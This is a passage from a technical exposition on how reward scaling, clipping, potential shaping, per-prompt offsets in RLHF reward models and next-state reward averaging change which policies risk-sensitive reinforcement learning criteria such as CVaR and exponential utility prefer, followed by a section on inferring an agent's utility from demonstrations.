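The drift can also reinforce itself, because the spread of returns depends on what the agent does. Suppose the programmer divides rewards by the standard deviation of returns and sets β = 0.1. An agent that gambles has a standard deviation of 5.5 and an effective β of 0.018, so it keeps gambling. An agent that takes the sure 5 has a standard deviation near 0 and a very high effective β, so it keeps playing safe. Whether an agent ends up gambling or playing safe may depend on its first few episodes.

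Clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, with the nearest end of the range. Unlike scaling, this can change even a risk-neutral agent's choice. The sure 5 becomes 1 and the flip becomes 1 or 0, so an agent that used to gamble now takes the sure reward. The upper limit discourages gambles on large prizes, while the lower limit encourages gambles that risk large losses, because a loss of 100 now counts the same as a loss of 1. An agent that maximizes CVaR of the clipped return may then accept a small chance of a very large loss to avoid frequent minor ones. Adjusting β, λ or α cannot undo this, because the clipped rewards no longer contain the size of the loss.

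A pure change of scale is easy to correct. After multiplying all rewards by c:

- Divide β or λ by c.
- Leave α and κ as they are.
- Multiply any target, threshold or starting stock by c.

With running normalization, c is one over the current estimate of spread, so the original β has to be multiplied by the new estimate each time the estimate changes. It is simpler to freeze the estimate before training, or to normalize only the network's inputs and outputs and apply the risk criterion to rewards in their original unit.

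## Shifting the reward and potential shaping

Potential shaping lowers every return from a starting state s₀ by that state's potential, Φ(s₀), provided Φ is 0 at terminal states. This never changes which policies maximize expected return. It can change which policies are optimal under a risk-sensitive objective, depending on the criterion and on whether the task always starts in the same state.

### One starting state

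If every episode starts in the same state, shaping lowers all returns by the same known amount, k = Φ(s₀). The entropic criterion, CVaR, and the mean minus a variance or standard-deviation penalty then fall by exactly k for every policy, so their rankings stay the same. For example, at α = 0.75 with k = 20, the CVaR of a sure 5 falls from 5 to −15 and that of the coin flip between 11 and 0 falls from 3.67 to −16.33, so the sure 5 is still ahead by 1.33.

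Power and logarithmic utilities lack this property. If Φ(s₀) = −20, shaping raises every return by 20, and an agent with square-root utility switches from the sure 5 to the flip. An agent with logarithmic utility switches once shaping adds more than 25 to every return. If Φ(s₀) is positive, the flip's worst return drops below 0, where neither utility is defined.

Potential shaping can also change which option an agent prefers when the objective has a fixed target. Suppose an agent maximizes the probability that its return is at least 4. Without shaping, it takes the sure 5, which always reaches the target. With Φ(s₀) = 2, the sure return drops to 3, which always misses, and the flip returns 9 or −2. The agent now chooses the flip because it reaches the target half the time.

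In both cases the designer can undo the effect by adjusting the reference point to match the shift in returns. If the agent ranks policies by E[u(w + G)], where w is its initial wealth, the designer should raise w by Φ(s₀). A target should be lowered by Φ(s₀), from 4 to 2 in the example.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step of an endless task also shifts all returns equally, so it has the same effects and needs the same correction.

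### A random starting state

When the starting state S₀ is random, the shift Φ(S₀) is random too. Expected return still falls by the same amount for every policy, but criteria that depend on the spread or tail of the returns are now applied to a different distribution.

Suppose an episode starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A the agent chooses between the sure 5 and the flip. In B it always receives 3. At α = 0.5, the safe policy has a CVaR of 3, because the worst half of its episodes are the ones that start in B. The worst half of the gambling policy's episodes contains equal shares of 0s from A and 3s from B, so its CVaR is 1.5.

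Now let Φ(A) = 20 and Φ(B) = 0, which lowers every return from A by 20:

| Φ(A) | Returns if safe | Returns if gambling | CVaR if safe | CVaR if gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 or 3 | 11, 0 or 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | −15 or 3 | −9, −20 or 3 | −15 | −14.5 |
| −20 | 25 or 3 | 31, 20 or 3 | 3 | 3 |

With Φ(A) = 20, gambling is the better policy. All returns from A are now below all returns from B, so the worst half of episodes is the half that starts in A. CVaR averages over all of these episodes, which makes the agent risk-neutral in A. With Φ(A) = −20, the worst half is the half that starts in B, so the action taken in A does not affect CVaR. The potential in effect sets a different tail level for each starting state. Smaller changes also flip the ranking, as long as Φ(A) exceeds Φ(B) by more than 7.

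Designers often base Φ on an estimate of the best expected return from each state. If the estimate is exact, Φ(A) = 5.5 and Φ(B) = 3, and the shaped return measures how far an episode's original return was above or below the best expected return from its starting state. The CVaR of shaped returns is a reasonable objective, but it differs from the CVaR of the original returns, and the designer who added the shaping rewards did not mean to change the objective.

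Mean-variance agents are also affected, as the formula for the variance of a difference shows:

Var(G − Φ(S₀)) = Var(G) + Var(Φ(S₀)) − 2 Cov(G, Φ(S₀)).

The second term is the same for every policy, because the agent cannot influence where it starts. The covariance does depend on the policy. In the example with Φ(A) = 20, the covariance is 10 for the safe policy and 12.5 for gambling, which has the higher mean return in A. At λ = 0.02, the safe policy originally scores 3.98 and gambling scores 3.92. Apart from the covariance term, shaping lowers both scores by 12. The covariance term adds 0.4 to the safe policy's score and 0.5 to gambling's, so the scores become −7.62 and −7.58, and gambling now scores higher. Gambling gains more because shaping puts returns from A far below returns from B, and a higher mean return in A narrows that gap.

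The designer can prevent this by giving every starting state the same potential. Alternatively, an algorithm that ranks complete episodes can add Φ(s₀) back to each return before ranking, since each episode's starting state is known. A third option is to put the hints into the initial value estimates and leave the rewards unchanged.

### Potentials that change, and randomness at the end

Some methods revise the potential during training as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe for expected return if each transition uses the old potential for the state it leaves and the new one for the state it reaches. Bahrpeyma shows that the shaping terms then sum to minus the potential that the starting state had when the episode began.

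If the potential changes during training, episodes can get different offsets even when they all start in the same state, and this distorts a tail criterion. Suppose Φ(s₀) rises from 0 to 20 halfway through collecting a batch of episodes. Shaping then lowers the returns of the late episodes by 20, so an algorithm that trains on the worst half of the batch will mostly pick those, whether or not anything went wrong in them. Adding back each episode's own starting potential removes the offsets here too.

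Under CVaR, the term left over at the end of an episode can change how options rank even if the agent's actions cannot influence it. Suppose there is no discounting, the only starting state has potential 0, and a coin that the agent cannot influence decides whether the episode ends in a state with potential 10 or −10. The leftover term has a mean of 0, but it turns the sure 5 into 15 or −5, with a CVaR of −5 at α = 0.5, and the flip for 11 or 0 into 21, 10, 1 or −10, with a CVaR of −4.5. This reverses their ranking. The potential should therefore be 0 at every terminal state, or at least the same number at all of them if episodes have a fixed length.

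### Why exponential utility keeps its optimal policies

Without discounting, an agent with exponential utility and β above 0 minimizes the mean of exp(−βG). Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in s and M(s) the mean of exp(−βG) from there under a given policy. After shaping, the quantity to minimize is

Σ μ(s) · exp(βΦ(s)) · M(s).

Shaping multiplies the weight of each starting state by exp(βΦ(s)), which is positive. Some policy achieves the smallest possible M from every starting state at once, so it minimizes the weighted sum of M for any positive weights. Any policy with a larger M from some possible starting state has a larger sum. Shaping therefore leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

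The order of the other policies can change, because how a loss in one starting state compares with a gain in another depends on the weights. Suppose the agent can choose between 3 and 1 in state B, and β = 0.1. One policy takes the sure 5 in A and the 1 in B, and another takes the flip in A and the 3 in B. Before shaping, the second policy is better, with a certainty equivalent of 3.52 against 2.80. With Φ(A) = 20, A gets about 7.4 times as much weight as B, and the first policy is better, with a certainty equivalent of −9.91 against −10.41. Taking the sure 5 in A and the 3 in B is best in both cases.

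This matters in practice if the agent cannot act optimally in every state, for instance because a small neural network has to handle all of them. The agent then has to trade off performance between starting states, and shaping changes how it does so.

The exponential objective keeps its optimal policies because it has both Independence and the shift property, which is also why it requires no memory of past reward.

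| Criterion | Policy order, one start | Optimal policies, random start | Policy order, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | same | same | same |
| Entropic, undiscounted | same | same | can change |
| CVaR | same | can change | can change |
| Mean minus variance penalty | same | can change | can change |
| Square root, logarithm or fixed target | can change | can change | can change |

Criteria that an agent applies afresh at every step, such as nested CVaR or the entropic recursion with a fixed β, are safer. Let ρ be the one-step criterion and V(s) the value of state s. If shaping lowers the value of every next state by its potential, then the shaped value of an action in s is

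ρ(R + γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(S′) − Φ(S′)]) = ρ(R + γV(S′)) − Φ(s).

The potentials of the next state cancel before ρ is applied, and the shift property lets us take Φ(s) outside ρ as a constant. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in s by Φ(s), as with ordinary Q-values, so the best action in each state stays the same.

### What an agent with a stock must adjust

An agent that tracks past reward in a stock can avoid all of these problems, because the stock holds its wealth or target. The agent must add Φ(s₀) to its initial stock. The usual update then keeps the shaped stock equal to the original stock plus the potential of the current state. The future shaped return is lower by the same potential, so the sum of the stock and the future return is the same as without shaping.

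In the earlier three-step corridor with γ = 0.9, potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 0 turned the rewards 0, 0 and 10 into 0.8, 0.7 and 7. Suppose the agent wants a discounted return of at least 8, which the original return of 8.1 just achieves:

| Rewards and starting stock | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | At the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, −8 | −8 | −8.89 | −9.88 | 0.14 |
| Shaped, −7 | −7 | −6.89 | −6.88 | 0.14 |
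| Shaped, −8 | −8 | −8 | −8.11 | −1.23 |

The first two rows differ by the potentials 1, 2, 3 and 0. In the last row the designer forgot the adjustment, so the agent appears to miss a target it has reached.

With a random start, the adjustment has to be made separately for each starting state. This also fixes the CVaR example, because the agent's starting stock is 20 higher in A than in B and its threshold again refers to the original returns. An algorithm that instead searches for a single starting stock for both states optimizes the CVaR of the shaped returns and gambles in A.

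An agent that puts its hints in its initial estimates instead of its rewards does not need to adjust its stock, but it may learn differently from an agent with shaped rewards. Bahrpeyma points out that, under Wiewiora's result, the two agents behave identically only if the rule for choosing actions is unaffected by adding the same constant to every action's value. Choosing the action with the highest value meets this condition, but choosing the one with the highest expected square root of the return does not.

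### Free offsets in rewards learned from comparisons

Offsets that differ between starting states also arise without reward shaping, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to give a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The prompt is the starting state and the answer is the trajectory.

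Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that only differences between scores matter. Both answers belong to the same prompt x, so any function c(x) added to both scores cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding c(x) leaves every preference probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore leave one free number per prompt, just as shaping leaves one per starting state.

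Skalse and colleagues found that comparisons between full trajectories leave much less freedom. They determine returns up to a single constant shared by all starting states, because the data include comparisons across starting states. For a language model, this would mean asking people whether a good answer to a tax question is better than a mediocre poem. Few could give a meaningful answer, and RLHF normally does not collect such comparisons.

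Standard RLHF does not need this information. The language model does not influence the prompts, so the offsets add the same amount, E[c(X)], to every policy's expected score. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model does not depend on the scores.

A tail criterion taken across prompts depends on the offset the reward model gives each prompt. For example, suppose two prompts, A and B, are equally common. On A the model can answer cautiously and score 5, or boldly and score 11 or 0 with equal chance. On B it always scores 3. Caution then has the higher CVaR at α = 0.5. A second reward model that scores every answer to A 20 points lower fits comparisons between answers to the same prompt exactly as well, but under it boldness has the higher CVaR. More comparisons of the same kind cannot settle which reward model is right. In practice the offsets are not arbitrary, because a neural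 network gives similar prompts similar offsets, but the comparisons do not correct them.

### How risk-averse preference learning handles the offsets

Some recent methods take the tail of returns across prompts. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, generate one answer for each prompt in a batch and update the language model only on the answers with the lowest returns. They begin with the whole batch, so that the model first learns what good answers look like, and gradually reduce the share they use to α. With GPT-2, a small model, this gave an average sentiment score of −0.44 on the most negative film-review prompts, compared with −1.16 for standard RLHF.

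These experiments avoid the offset problem because their scores came from ready-made sentiment and toxicity classifiers. These classifiers put every text on one scale, so a low score means much the same on any prompt. With a reward model fitted to comparisons within prompts, the same selection rule would pick some answers because their prompts have low offsets, not because the answers are bad.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, want a language model to do well even if the mix of prompts changes after training. They fit a reward model to comparisons and then maximize the expected score under the worst mix of prompts within a set distance of the training mix. Offsets affect which prompts count as the worst. This would not matter for a model that could do its best on every prompt separately, as with exponential utility.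 A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so the extra weight on low-offset prompts can make it worse on others. The method still improved performance on unfamiliar tasks in their experiments, so the offsets did not cancel its benefits there.

Per-prompt offsets don't change which policy is best if the tail is taken within each prompt. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compute the CVaR of each prompt's possible answers and then average over prompts. A second network learns a separate CVaR threshold for each prompt. Adding c(x) to the scores for prompt x shifts that prompt's threshold and CVaR by c(x), and the average by E[c(X)], whatever the policy. In the example with A and B, caution scores 4 and boldness 1.5 without the offset of −20, and −6 and −8.5 with it, so caution scores higher in both cases. Liu and colleagues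 describe the earlier method of Chaudhary and colleagues as having the same objective, but that method's algorithm ranks answers to different prompts together.

The language model takes α as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution after training. On a test of harmful answers at α = 0.2, a level not used in its training, a 70-million-parameter version scored 8.54. A model trained only for that level scored 8.58, and one trained for α = 0.9 scored only 5.57.

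The drawback of computing CVaR within each prompt is that it ignores differences between prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 always leads to an answer with a true score of −100, and all other answers score 0. The average of the within-prompt CVaRs is −1 at every α, the same as the mean, while CVaR across prompts at α = 0.01 is −100. The within-prompt version therefore does not address the risk that a model fails completely on a few rare prompts.

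*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also considers one prompt at a time, but applies a nested criterion with the shift property to the successive pieces of an answer. It builds on direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method's implied reward contains a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when the training loss compares two answers to the same prompt.

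A different source of risk is that the reward model may be wrong. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, minimize worst-case regret, the gap between the model's expected score and the best achievable under the same reward function. If the scores for a prompt can be wrong by a total of δ, and the model gives answer i, with score rᵢ, a probability of πᵢ, the worst-case regret is

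δ + maxᵢ(rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢrᵢ.

An offset raises the maximum and the sum equally, so it cancels in the regret. A worst-case score with the same separate error budget for each prompt would also tolerate the offset, because the score would move by c(x) for every policy. But regret worked much better in the experiments, peaking at 1.43, compared with 0.79 for the worst-case score and 1.27 for a standard method. These results were measured by a separate reward model that stood in for true quality.

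Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, avoid reward scores. Their language model plays a game against an opponent that answers the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. They apply a risk measure to how this probability varies with the opponent's answer. Because the two players' probabilities add up to 1, the shift property lets a single model find the solution by playing against itself. Probabilities have no arbitrary offset, but they also do not measure stakes, so losing badly on a trivial prompt counts as much as on a dangerous one.

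A designer who does want a tail across prompts can subtract a reference score from each answer's score, such as the average score of the original model's answers to the same prompt. The offset then cancels. If the original model always answers A cautiously, caution has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5 and boldness has −2.5, with or without the offset of −20. This method finds prompts on which training has made the model worse, but it misses prompts on which the original model was already dangerous. To find those as well, the designer needs data with an absolute meaning, such as labels that mark each answer as acceptable or not by the same standard for every prompt.

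## Averaging or redistributing reward over next states

A designer can undo a change of scale by adjusting β or λ, and potential shaping by adding the starting potential back to each return. Next-state redistribution usually has no such correction. It preserves each action's mean reward, but it can lower an action's value without limit under a risk-averse criterion, or remove all of the action's risk.

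### The gamble before and after averaging

In this example, the task ends after the earlier action, which pays 11 or 0 with equal chance, depending on the next state. The alternative pays 5 for certain. The table gives the action's value under these rewards and under the two earlier redistributions of them.

| Criterion | 11 or 0 | 5.5 either way | 1,000,011 or −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
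| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 4.06 | 5.5 | about −999,993 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 3.67 | 5.5 | about −333,330 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.05 | 3.99 | 5.5 | about −50 billion |

With the original rewards, all three risk-averse agents take the sure 5. After averaging, the gamble's reward is a sure 5.5, which is better than a sure 5 whatever an agent's attitude to risk. All three therefore switch to the gamble, as does any other agent that used to refuse it. If the outcome the designer cares about is still 11 or 0, these agents now take a gamble they were supposed to refuse.

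No choice of β, α or λ can correct this, because averaging gives both the mild gamble and the enormous one a reward of 5.5, and a cautious agent can no longer tell them apart by their reward.

Averaging can also add risk. Suppose a shop sells an item for 11 either today or tomorrow, with equal chance, so its total is always 11. If the designer averages only today's reward, the total becomes 5.5 or 16.5. Without discounting, averaging a reward R changes the variance of the return by

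−Var(R) − 2 Cov(R, G′),

where G′ is the return from later steps. In the shop, Var(R) is 30.25 and the covariance is −30.25, so the variance rises from 0 to 30.25.

### Where averaging happens

Many papers write the reward as R(s, a), including recent work on risk such as Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. This loses nothing if the reward really does not depend on the next state. If it does, the usual conversion is

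R(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′),

which is a next-state redistribution. Replacing a noisy reward by its mean has the same effect. Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, warn that an agent which learns a reward for each state and action, as in Q-learning, will get risk-sensitive objectives wrong for this reason.

Keeping a stock does not help if the algorithm updates it with averaged rewards. In the earlier example with γ = 0.5 and a target of 6, the agent takes the sure 5 after a first reward of 4 and the flip after a first reward of 0. If the designer replaces the first reward with its mean of 2, the stock after that reward is always −8 and the agent always takes the sure 5, which lowers its true CVaR at α = 0.5 from 2.75 to 2.5.

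Averaging is appropriate when the noise comes only from measurement. If five people rate the same outcome differently, an agent trained on single ratings would treat their disagreement as risk in the outcome.

Muni and colleagues use "redistribution" in another sense. In the original stock method for CVaR, the agent gets its only reward at the end. Muni and colleagues spread that reward over time by paying the agent at each step for reducing its shortfall. With stock z and x₋ = max(−x, 0), the reward is

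z₋ − (r + z)₋.

The next stock is z′ = (r + z)/γ, so this equals γΦ(z′) − Φ(z) with Φ(z) = −z₋, which has the form of potential shaping on the enlarged state. Because Φ is unbounded, the leftover term γⁿΦ(zₙ) does not vanish as n grows. It converges to minus the final shortfall, the quantity the agent should maximize, so the new rewards keep the CVaR optimum.

### An inventory problem and its repair

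Ma and Yu measured the effect of averaging in a small inventory problem. A shop with room for two units starts empty and trades for two periods. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, each unit sells for 8, and unsold units are worth 1 each at the end. Demand in each period is 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If the shop is empty and orders two units, its reward for the period is −8, 0 or 8, depending on how many it sells, and the averaged reward is 0.

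Their criterion is a form of value-at-risk: the highest probability, over all policies, that the total reaches a target.

| Target for the total | Best probability, true rewards | Best probability, averaged rewards |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| More than 7.5 | 0.6875 | 0.25 |

Averaging the rewards also changes which events let the shop reach 9. With the averaged rewards, it can do so only by selling nothing in the first period and then having stock left over at the end. With the true rewards, a shop that sells nothing in the first period has lost 8 and can finish with at most 8. To reach 9, it must begin with at least one sale and then place a new order.

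The error persists in longer tasks. Over 500 periods, Ma and Yu's estimates of the probability for a target near 1,600 differ by about 0.2.

They fix this by turning each transition into its own state and attaching the transition's reward to that state. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) extends this to random rewards and randomized policies. Each new state records the previous state, the action, the state reached and the reward received. Every policy for the original task has a counterpart in the new task that produces the same rewards one step later, and dividing the rewards by γ corrects for the delay.

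In an endless version of the inventory problem with γ = 0.95, the largest gap in cumulative probability between the estimated and simulated return distributions was 0.145 with averaged rewards and 0.012 with the repair. Both estimates rely on returns being approximately normal, which may explain the repair's remaining error.

The drawback is a larger state space. A task with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 possible rewards can need 10 · 4 · 10 · 5 + 10 = 2,010 states. Ma and Yu (2019) show in *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping* that, for a fixed policy, new states can merge if they share the state reached and the reward received, which leaves at most 60 states in this example. They also found that averaging gives wrong values for exponential utility and for the mean minus a standard-deviation penalty.

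An algorithm needs the repair only if it requires rewards that depend on the state alone, or only on the state and action. Howard and Matheson's recursion for exponential utility doesn't need it, because it keeps R(s, a, s′) inside the average over next states. The repair records only the latest reward, so an agent that optimizes CVaR or the probability of reaching a target still needs a stock of accumulated reward.

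### Models that reproduce only expected values

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model that predicts next states and rewards, then plans with it. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2021 that if a model gives the correct expected return for every policy, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment, even if the model is inaccurate in other ways. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) shows that this guarantee does not hold for risk-sensitive objectives.

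Their example has one state, two actions and γ = ½. One action always gives a reward of 0. The other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, and repeating it forever gives a return distributed uniformly between −2 and 2. A model in which both actions always give 0 has the correct expected return for every policy, but it makes the two actions identical. At α = 0.1, the true CVaR of always taking the risky action is −1.8, close to the worst possible return of −2. A planner that breaks the tie in favour of the risky action therefore gets a CVaR 1.8 lower than it would by always taking the safe one.

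Kastner and colleagues proved that planning with such models is always safe only for criteria that rank policies by their mean return. Their proof uses a model that replaces two reward distributions with the mean they share, which removes any difference that a criterion could use to distinguish them.

A model that gives the correct return distribution for every policy works for any criterion that depends only on that distribution. Such a model is hard to learn, so Kastner and colleagues match a few chosen statistics of the distribution instead. Matching the mean and variance is enough for the mean-variance criterion, but not for CVaR in general.

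They tested this approximation on CVaR anyway. In three small environments, they learned models that matched the first two moments of the return, using 1,000 random policies and 20 training runs. At α = 0.5, planning with these models gave better CVaR than planning with models that matched only expected returns. In a simulated option-trading task with 10,000 interactions, adding their type of model to an existing algorithm improved CVaR at levels below about 0.8. The model that matched only expected returns did poorly at low levels, where spread matters most.

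Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, that a common family of training losses favours models with too little spread. The family includes the loss used for MuZero, a system that learned Go, chess and video games by planning with a learned model. The loss is the squared difference between the value of a next state sampled from the model and the value of one observed in the environment.

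Suppose the true next state is worth 11 or 0 with equal chance. A correct model samples independently of the environment and disagrees with it half of the time, so its average squared loss is ½ · 121 = 60.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 5.5 has a loss of 30.25. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the variance of the model's predictions. Both models then score 30.25, so the loss no longer penalizes spread, but it still doesn't favor the correct amount of spread.

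Other approaches keep the information that a risk-sensitive planner needs. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns how a policy's discounted visits to each state vary between trajectories, whereas an ordinary occupancy measure gives only their average. The method can then predict the return distribution for a reward not used in training, and compare policies by CVaR.

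Expected values for enough different rewards can also determine the full dynamics. For example, if the only reward is 1 for landing in state X on the next step, an action's expected return is the probability that it leads to X. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that Q-values uniquely determine the transition probabilities under certain conditions on the goals and rewards.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that agents trained in models with random transitions typically maximize expected return, which ignores the predicted spread. An agent that does use the spread may rely on errors in it. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) proposes checking learned return distributions directly by finding the states where they imply a substantial difference in risk between actions, then running those actions repeatedly in the environment to see whether the difference is real.

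### A general test for reward changes

Let G be a policy's return before a reward change and G̃ its return afterwards. Suppose there is one constant k such that, for every policy,

G̃ has the same distribution as G + k.

The change then preserves the order of policies under any criterion that depends only on the return distribution and tolerates constant shifts. Because the criterion depends only on the distribution, it ranks the new returns as it would rank the old returns plus k, and adding k to all of them does not change their order. The constant must be the same for every policy, since otherwise the change could favour some policies over others.

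The test allows the returns of individual trajectories to change. If a coin flip gives a reward of 11 or 0 and the task then ends, the designer can swap the rewards for heads and tails because the return distribution stays the same. The swap is unsafe in the shop where the total is always 11, because it would produce totals of 0 or 22. Next-state redistribution never changes a policy's mean return, so it can pass the test only with k = 0, which requires every policy's return distribution to stay the same.

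A single criterion may tolerate changes that fail the test, because it may depend on only part of the distribution. The mean tolerates every redistribution. For an action with four equally likely rewards of 0, 5, 10 and 12, CVaR at α = 0.5 is 2.5, and it remains 2.5 if the last two rewards both become 11.

Square-root utility and criteria with a fixed target do not tolerate shifts, so the test covers them only if k = 0. It does not cover nested criteria at all, because they depend on more than the return distribution.

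The table shows which changes preserve the policy order when β, λ, α and any initial wealth stay fixed, and which corrections are available. "No" means the order can change. The shaping rows assume a potential of 0 at terminal states.

| Change to the reward | Mean | Entropic | CVaR | Mean minus variance penalty | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by c above 0 | yes | no; divide β by c | yes | no; divide λ by c | yes |
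| Add a constant per step, if tasks are endless and discounted or all have the same length | yes | yes | yes | yes | no; subtract the total shift from initial wealth |
| Potential shaping, one starting state | yes | yes | yes | yes | no; add Φ(s₀) to initial wealth |
| Potential shaping, random start with unequal potentials | yes | optimal policies only | no; add Φ(s₀) to each return | no; add Φ(s₀) to each return | no; add Φ(s₀) to initial wealth |
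| Redistribute or average over next states | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Change rewards for impossible transitions | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

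## Inferring risk attitude when the reward is known

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent is risk-neutral and infers its reward from its behaviour. An observer can instead treat the reward as known and infer the agent's attitude to risk. For example, an agent that turns down a coin flip between 11 and 0 for a sure 5 is not risk-neutral. But square-root utility, the entropic criterion at β = 0.1 and CVaR at α = 0.5 all lead to this choice, so an observer who sees only this choice cannot tell which of them the agent uses.

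### Inferring a utility of the return

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) assumes that the observed agent (the expert) maximizes E[U(G)]. The task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the observer knows these rewards but not U. The utility is continuous and strictly increasing, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H to fix its scale. The expert's choices may depend on the reward collected so far, which is necessary to maximize E[U(G)] for most nonlinear utilities.

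If the environment is deterministic, an observer can learn nothing about U from the expert's behaviour. Each plan leads to one certain return, and every increasing utility ranks certain returns in the same order. For example, an expert with square-root utility and one with squared utility both pick the trajectory with the highest return, so more observations don't help tell them apart.

### The utilities that one environment leaves possible

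Randomness helps, but a single environment usually leaves many utilities possible. In an example by Lazzati and Metelli with H = 2, the expert chooses action A over action B:

| Return | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.35 | 1.4 |

The choice is optimal if

0.4U(1) + 0.5U(1.5) + 0.1U(2) ≥ 0.2U(1) + 0.8U(1.5).

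Since U(2) = 2, this simplifies to

U(1.5) ≥ 0 and U(1.5) ≤ ⅔U(1) + ⅓ · 2.

The right side of the upper limit is the expected utility of a gamble that pays 1 with probability ⅔ and 2 with probability ⅓. The expert must like this gamble at least as much as a certain payoff of 1.5, although the gamble's mean is 1.33. This rules out all linear and concave utilities.

The utilities that make the observed behaviour optimal form the feasible set. In this example, it contains one third of the possible pairs (U(1), U(1.5)), measured by area, including (0.1, 0.2) and (1.8, 1.85). Suppose the expert must then choose between a sure 1 and a coin flip for 0 or 2, which has an expected utility of 1. An expert with U(1) = 0.1 takes the flip, and one with U(1) = 1.8 takes the sure 1. Watching the expert choose A over B therefore does not help to predict whether it will take the flip.

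Lazzati and Metelli prove that such failures can occur when only the transition probabilities change. In their proof, one action returns 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal chance, and the expert prefers it to an even chance of 0.25 or 0.75. The alternative then changes to a 30% chance of 1 and a 70% chance of 0. Two utilities that both fit the original choice now disagree:

| U(0.25) | U(0.75) | U(1) | Four equally likely returns | 30% chance of 1 | Choice |
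|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.505 | 0.597 | 30% chance of 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.748 | 0.597 | four equally likely returns |

No policy is optimal under both utilities in the changed environment. The jump from 0.02 to 1.99 is extreme, and an observer might reasonably exclude it. But in a similar proof for changed rewards, the two utilities differ only in whether U(1) is 0.9 or 0.8, and that difference reverses the choice.

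A utility function that fits an expert's choices can also be a bad guide for imitating the expert. Suppose the expert takes a sure 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1. One fitting utility makes the two options equal, so a learner that adopts it may take the gamble, which is optimal under that utility. Under another fitting utility, with U(0.5) = 1.099 and U(1) = 1.1, taking the gamble loses one unit of expected utility on a scale from 0 to 2.

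### Identifying the utility from many environments

Observing the expert in more environments can shrink the feasible set to a single utility. Lazzati and Metelli consider any fixed set of at least three states, any fixed set of at least two actions and any fixed horizon of at least two steps. They show that the observer can identify U exactly if, for every possible starting state, transition function and reward function on these sets, the observer learns all the deterministic policies that are optimal for the expert.

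The proof uses the standard gamble, the vNM method of measuring utility by indifference. In this framework's environments, no single action can produce the natural lottery between returns of H and 0, because the reward for an action does not depend on the next state. Both outcomes would share the same first reward, but it would have to be 1 for a return of H and 0 for a return of 0.

The proof gets around this with three smaller gambles. For H = 2, let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of the better outcome at which the expert is indifferent:

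| Sure return | Gamble | Indifference probability | Linear utility | Utility √(2G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 or 1 | q₁ | 0.5 | 0.543 |
| 1 | 1.5 or 0.5 | q₂ | 0.5 | 0.566 |
| 0.5 | 1 or 0 | q₃ | 0.5 | 0.707 |

Each indifference gives one equation, and solving the three together gives

U(1) = 2q₁q₂ / [1 − q₂(1 − q₁) − (1 − q₂)q₃].

This is 1 for the linear utility and about 1.41 for the square root. Once the observer knows U(1), one more gamble gives the utility of any other return.

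The theorem requires information about infinitely many environments, including every tie between policies. In practice, an observer could approximate each indifference probability by noting where the expert's choice switches. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions locate it to within about 0.001 if the expert never makes a mistake. The expert must also have the same utility in every environment, which is a strong assumption about people.

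### Testing and extracting utilities

With limited data, Lazzati and Metelli look for utilities that make the expert nearly optimal. They measure how badly a utility fits by the expected utility that the expert would lose by acting as it did, if that utility were its own:

loss(U) = max_π E_π[U(G)] − E_expert[U(G)].

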